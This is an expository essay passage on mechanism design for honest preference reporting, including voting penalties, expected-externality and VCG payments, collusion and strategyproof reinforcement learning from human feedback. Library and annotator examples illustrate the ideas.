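Smaller penalties for false votes can still encourage honesty. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's utilities adding up to 1. Suppose one member values the quiet evening at 0.5, a talk at 0.4 and the concert at 0.1, and the other two vote for the talk and the concert. If she votes honestly, the three-way tie is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for the talk, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if each person must also attend the event they vote for once, an honest vote gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a false one gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80,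 so she votes honestly. Across all possible utilities, this requirement cuts the share of people whose best vote depends on the others' votes from one third to one ninth.

Honest demonstrations reveal only what each person likes best. If one member values three events at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle event has the highest total, but neither will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the machine let people take turns choosing and grant each person each option only once, so that everyone has to move on to her next preference. With *n* options, the best possible total is then at most on the order of √(*n* log *n*) times what the machine achieves on average.

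### Paying people to be honest

Economists often deal with this problem by adding payments. Suppose the hall will have a quiet evening unless the assistant changes it to a concert, and that we measure utility in money. The change is worth 2 to Ben if he is a C and −1 if he is a Q. It is worth −1 to Ada on an ordinary day and −3 if she has an exam the next morning. Total utility is highest if the concert goes ahead only when Ben is a C and Ada has no exam, but without payments, Ada will always say she has an exam.

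d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, analysed such problems with and without assumptions about what people believe about each other. The payment rule named after them, which dates from 1979, uses such beliefs. It gives each person the *expected externality* of her answer, meaning its average effect on everyone else. As Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, writes it, the payment to person *i* is

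*G*ᵢ − (the average of everyone else's *G*),

where *G*ᵢ is the expected externality of *i*'s answer. All these payments add up to zero.

Suppose the designers think there is a 40% chance that Ben is a C. If Ada says she has no exam, Ben gets a concert worth 2 with probability 0.4, so her answer is worth 0.8 to him on average and he pays her 0.8. If she says she has an exam, he pays nothing for her answer. The table gives what Ada can expect if she shares the designers' estimate.

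| Ada's situation | Says she has no exam | Says she has an exam |
|---|---|---|
| No exam | 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Exam | 0.8 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.4 | 0 |

Ada now does best by being honest in both situations. Ben also pays for his answer. If the designers think Ada has an exam half the time, saying he is a C harms her by 0.5 on average, so he pays her 0.5. A C values the concert enough to pay this, and a Q has no reason to ask for one. The full formula also transfers a fixed 0.6 from Ada to Ben whatever they say, so that neither profits from the payments on average.

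This works because Ada and the designers agree on the 40%. Suppose she knows Ben better and thinks there is a 90% chance that he is a C. If she has no exam, telling the truth gives her 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so she claims to have one. The concert then doesn't take place, although it would probably have raised the total. If she has an exam but thinks the chance is only 20%, saying she has none gives her 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If Ben turns out to be a C, the assistant will hold a concert that does more harm than good.

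Ada is honest in both situations only if her estimate lies between 27% and 80%. The range is this wide because she has only two possible answers. If her loss could be any amount, even a small disagreement with the designers could lead her to overstate or understate it. *Mechanism Design for Fair Allocation* (2015) spells out the usual assumption, which is a common prior that the designer shares.

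Other problems remain even when the prior is right. If Ada has an exam, she expects to lose 0.4 overall and would rather not take part. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) notes that with mechanisms of this kind, some people may be unwilling to join once they know their own preferences.

Csóka shows that people can also cheat together. In one example, three people each value a project at −6 or 10. If only one likes it, it should not go ahead. But if the supporter persuades one opponent to claim to like it too, the project is approved and the pair's joint utility rises from 1 to 6, which is enough to compensate the opponent. Csóka describes a variant that handles people's answers one at a time. Whenever an answer changes what someone else can expect, that person pays or receives the difference. This makes such pacts unprofitable, but the variant still depends on the prior.

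### Doing without a prior

The economist Robert Wilson objected in the 1980s to theories that treat people's probabilistic beliefs about each other as common knowledge. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris later studied which rules keep people honest whatever they believe about one another. If each person knows what every outcome is worth to her, such a rule often has to make honesty her best choice whatever the others say.

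A simple solution of this kind to Ada and Ben's problem is for Ben to pay Ada 1.5 whenever the concert takes place. Both are then honest whatever the probabilities, because 1.5 is more than Ada loses without an exam, less than she loses with one, and less than a C gains. The designers need to know which values are possible but not how likely they are. If Ada's loss and Ben's gain could be any amount, a fixed price would rule out some good decisions. At 1.5, for example, Ada would refuse a concert from which she would lose 2, even if Ben would gain 4.

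The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules get every such case right. In their best-known form, each person pays for the harm that her answer does to the others, as they report it. Ben would pay 2 for that concert. The money has to leave the group, because if Ada received it, she would gain by overstating her loss. Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that no payment rule can always choose the option with the best total, make honesty each person's best strategy whatever the others say, and keep all the money among the participants.

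| Payment rule (as compared by Csóka) | When honesty is best | Needs a prior | Payments balance | Resists collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Whatever the others say | No | No | No |
| Expected externality | On average, if the others are honest | Yes | Yes | No |
| One answer at a time | On average, if the others are honest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some recent systems replace the stated prior with a sample. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews neural networks that learn auction rules from example bids. Training penalises the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting, but it can underestimate this gain if its search misses the best lie. Bidders may also misreport when they differ from those in the sample. Designers can plan for a set of priors, but An and Du cite work showing that a rule built for the worst case in the set may fail abruptly if the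 true prior lies just outside it.

### Strategy-proof learning from human feedback

Annotators who train a language model could in principle receive payments like these, but Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider them often impractical. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they look for methods that work without money. They call a method *strategyproof* if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

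They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test. In one example, two annotators judge two answers. One cares only about detail and the other only about warmth (the paper leaves the qualities unnamed). The first answer scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, the first answer wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the second answer wins and her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

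A single annotator can do much more damage than this by pretending to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including her, values, if the answer she prefers happens to have it. In the worst case, almost all of the achievable utility is lost.

Strategyproof methods can also fall far short of the best total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that with *k* annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best total in the worst case. Suppose each of a hundred members has a favourite event that is worth 1 to her and that nobody else wants, and everyone values the same talk at 0.99. The talk would give a total of 99, but if a rule lets one member decide, she picks her favourite event and the total is 1.

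To avoid this result, they assume that the system can adjust each feature of its answers independently of the others. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median across annotators, and chooses cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three members want two, three and six quiet evenings, the median is three, and the member who wants six cannot raise it by asking for ten. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to misreport, which shrinks as each annotator answers more questions.

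Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method approaches the best total as the number of annotators and answers grows, but this requires the median to be close to the average. In the library, sixty members value the concert at 1 less than the quiet evening, and forty value it at 2 more. The quiet evening wins by the median but the concert wins by the average, and adding members in the same proportions will not change that. Exaggeration has little effect on the median because the median does not reflect how strongly people feel, but for the same reason it leaves out the Cs' honest claim to care more.

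*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that settle each question separately by a vote on which side people favour. An annotator cannot gain by misreporting, because only the direction of her preference counts. One such rule draws a person at random for each question and follows her choice. The designers can give people unequal chances of being drawn, but they must fix those chances beforehand, independently of what people report.

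A machine that uses a posterior as weights breaks that last condition, since the weights come from people's own choices. Another proposal from Wojtowicz and colleagues also breaks it. That proposal guarantees everyone a minimum level of utility by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it, so a member could gain weight by appearing to be badly served.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled feedback can be strategyproof. The apparent conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues comes from a difference in how the system uses the feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that answers at random, in proportion to the annotators' votes, so each vote shifts the odds a little and no annotator can do better than by voting for the answer she prefers. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues study look for the answer with the highest total, so an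 annotator can sometimes change the winner by exaggerating. Developers commonly train language models to score as highly as they can on the learned reward, which is closer to the second case. The proof also assumes that annotators never make mistakes and that the questions in training match those in use. If honest annotators do make mistakes, one who answers with unusual care gains influence, as Ada did.

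Drawing a member at random each Friday would give the library an average of 0.68, compared with 0.8 from always holding the concert. The loss can be far greater when a small group feels very strongly and the majority hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In those sets, the random draw lost only a limited share of the best total. Their estimates of how strongly people feel come from a Bradley-Terry model, so the estimates may partly reflect how consistently people choose.

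### Do annotators answer strategically?

These theorems describe what an annotator could gain by answering strategically, but most annotators may not try to. Someone paid to compare hundreds of responses has little to gain from the resulting model and may not know how the developer will combine the answers. One annotator among thousands also has little influence on the model.

Careless answers may be a more common problem than deliberate misrepresentation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. People without an opinion have nothing to misrepresent, but the result also means that the verdicts depend heavily on who is in the pool, which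 would help an organised group that wanted to change them.

One such group was the pranksters who taught Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, to make racist remarks. Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and it took them less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced consequences for such remarks.

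The problem may grow as developers learn from their own users. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), earlier research on annotators' incentives usually assumes contracted professionals. Users will live with the system they help train, so they have more reason to influence it than contractors do. The paper proposes showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and trusting users more if they prefer the better model's answers. This would catch people who answer at random, but a strategic user could pass by choosing the better answer whenever she has no stake in the question.

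A direct test would ask the same people twice, once when they believe their answers will shape a system they use and once when they believe nobody will act on their answers. If more of them gave extreme answers in the first case, that would be evidence that some people answer strategically.

Checks on annotators can also give them a reason to be dishonest. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists choices that developers face, such as whether to compare answers with the designers' own and whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. In a town where 95% of members are Qs, Ben's honest answers would be unexpected, so he has reason to answer like a Q if he wants to keep the job.
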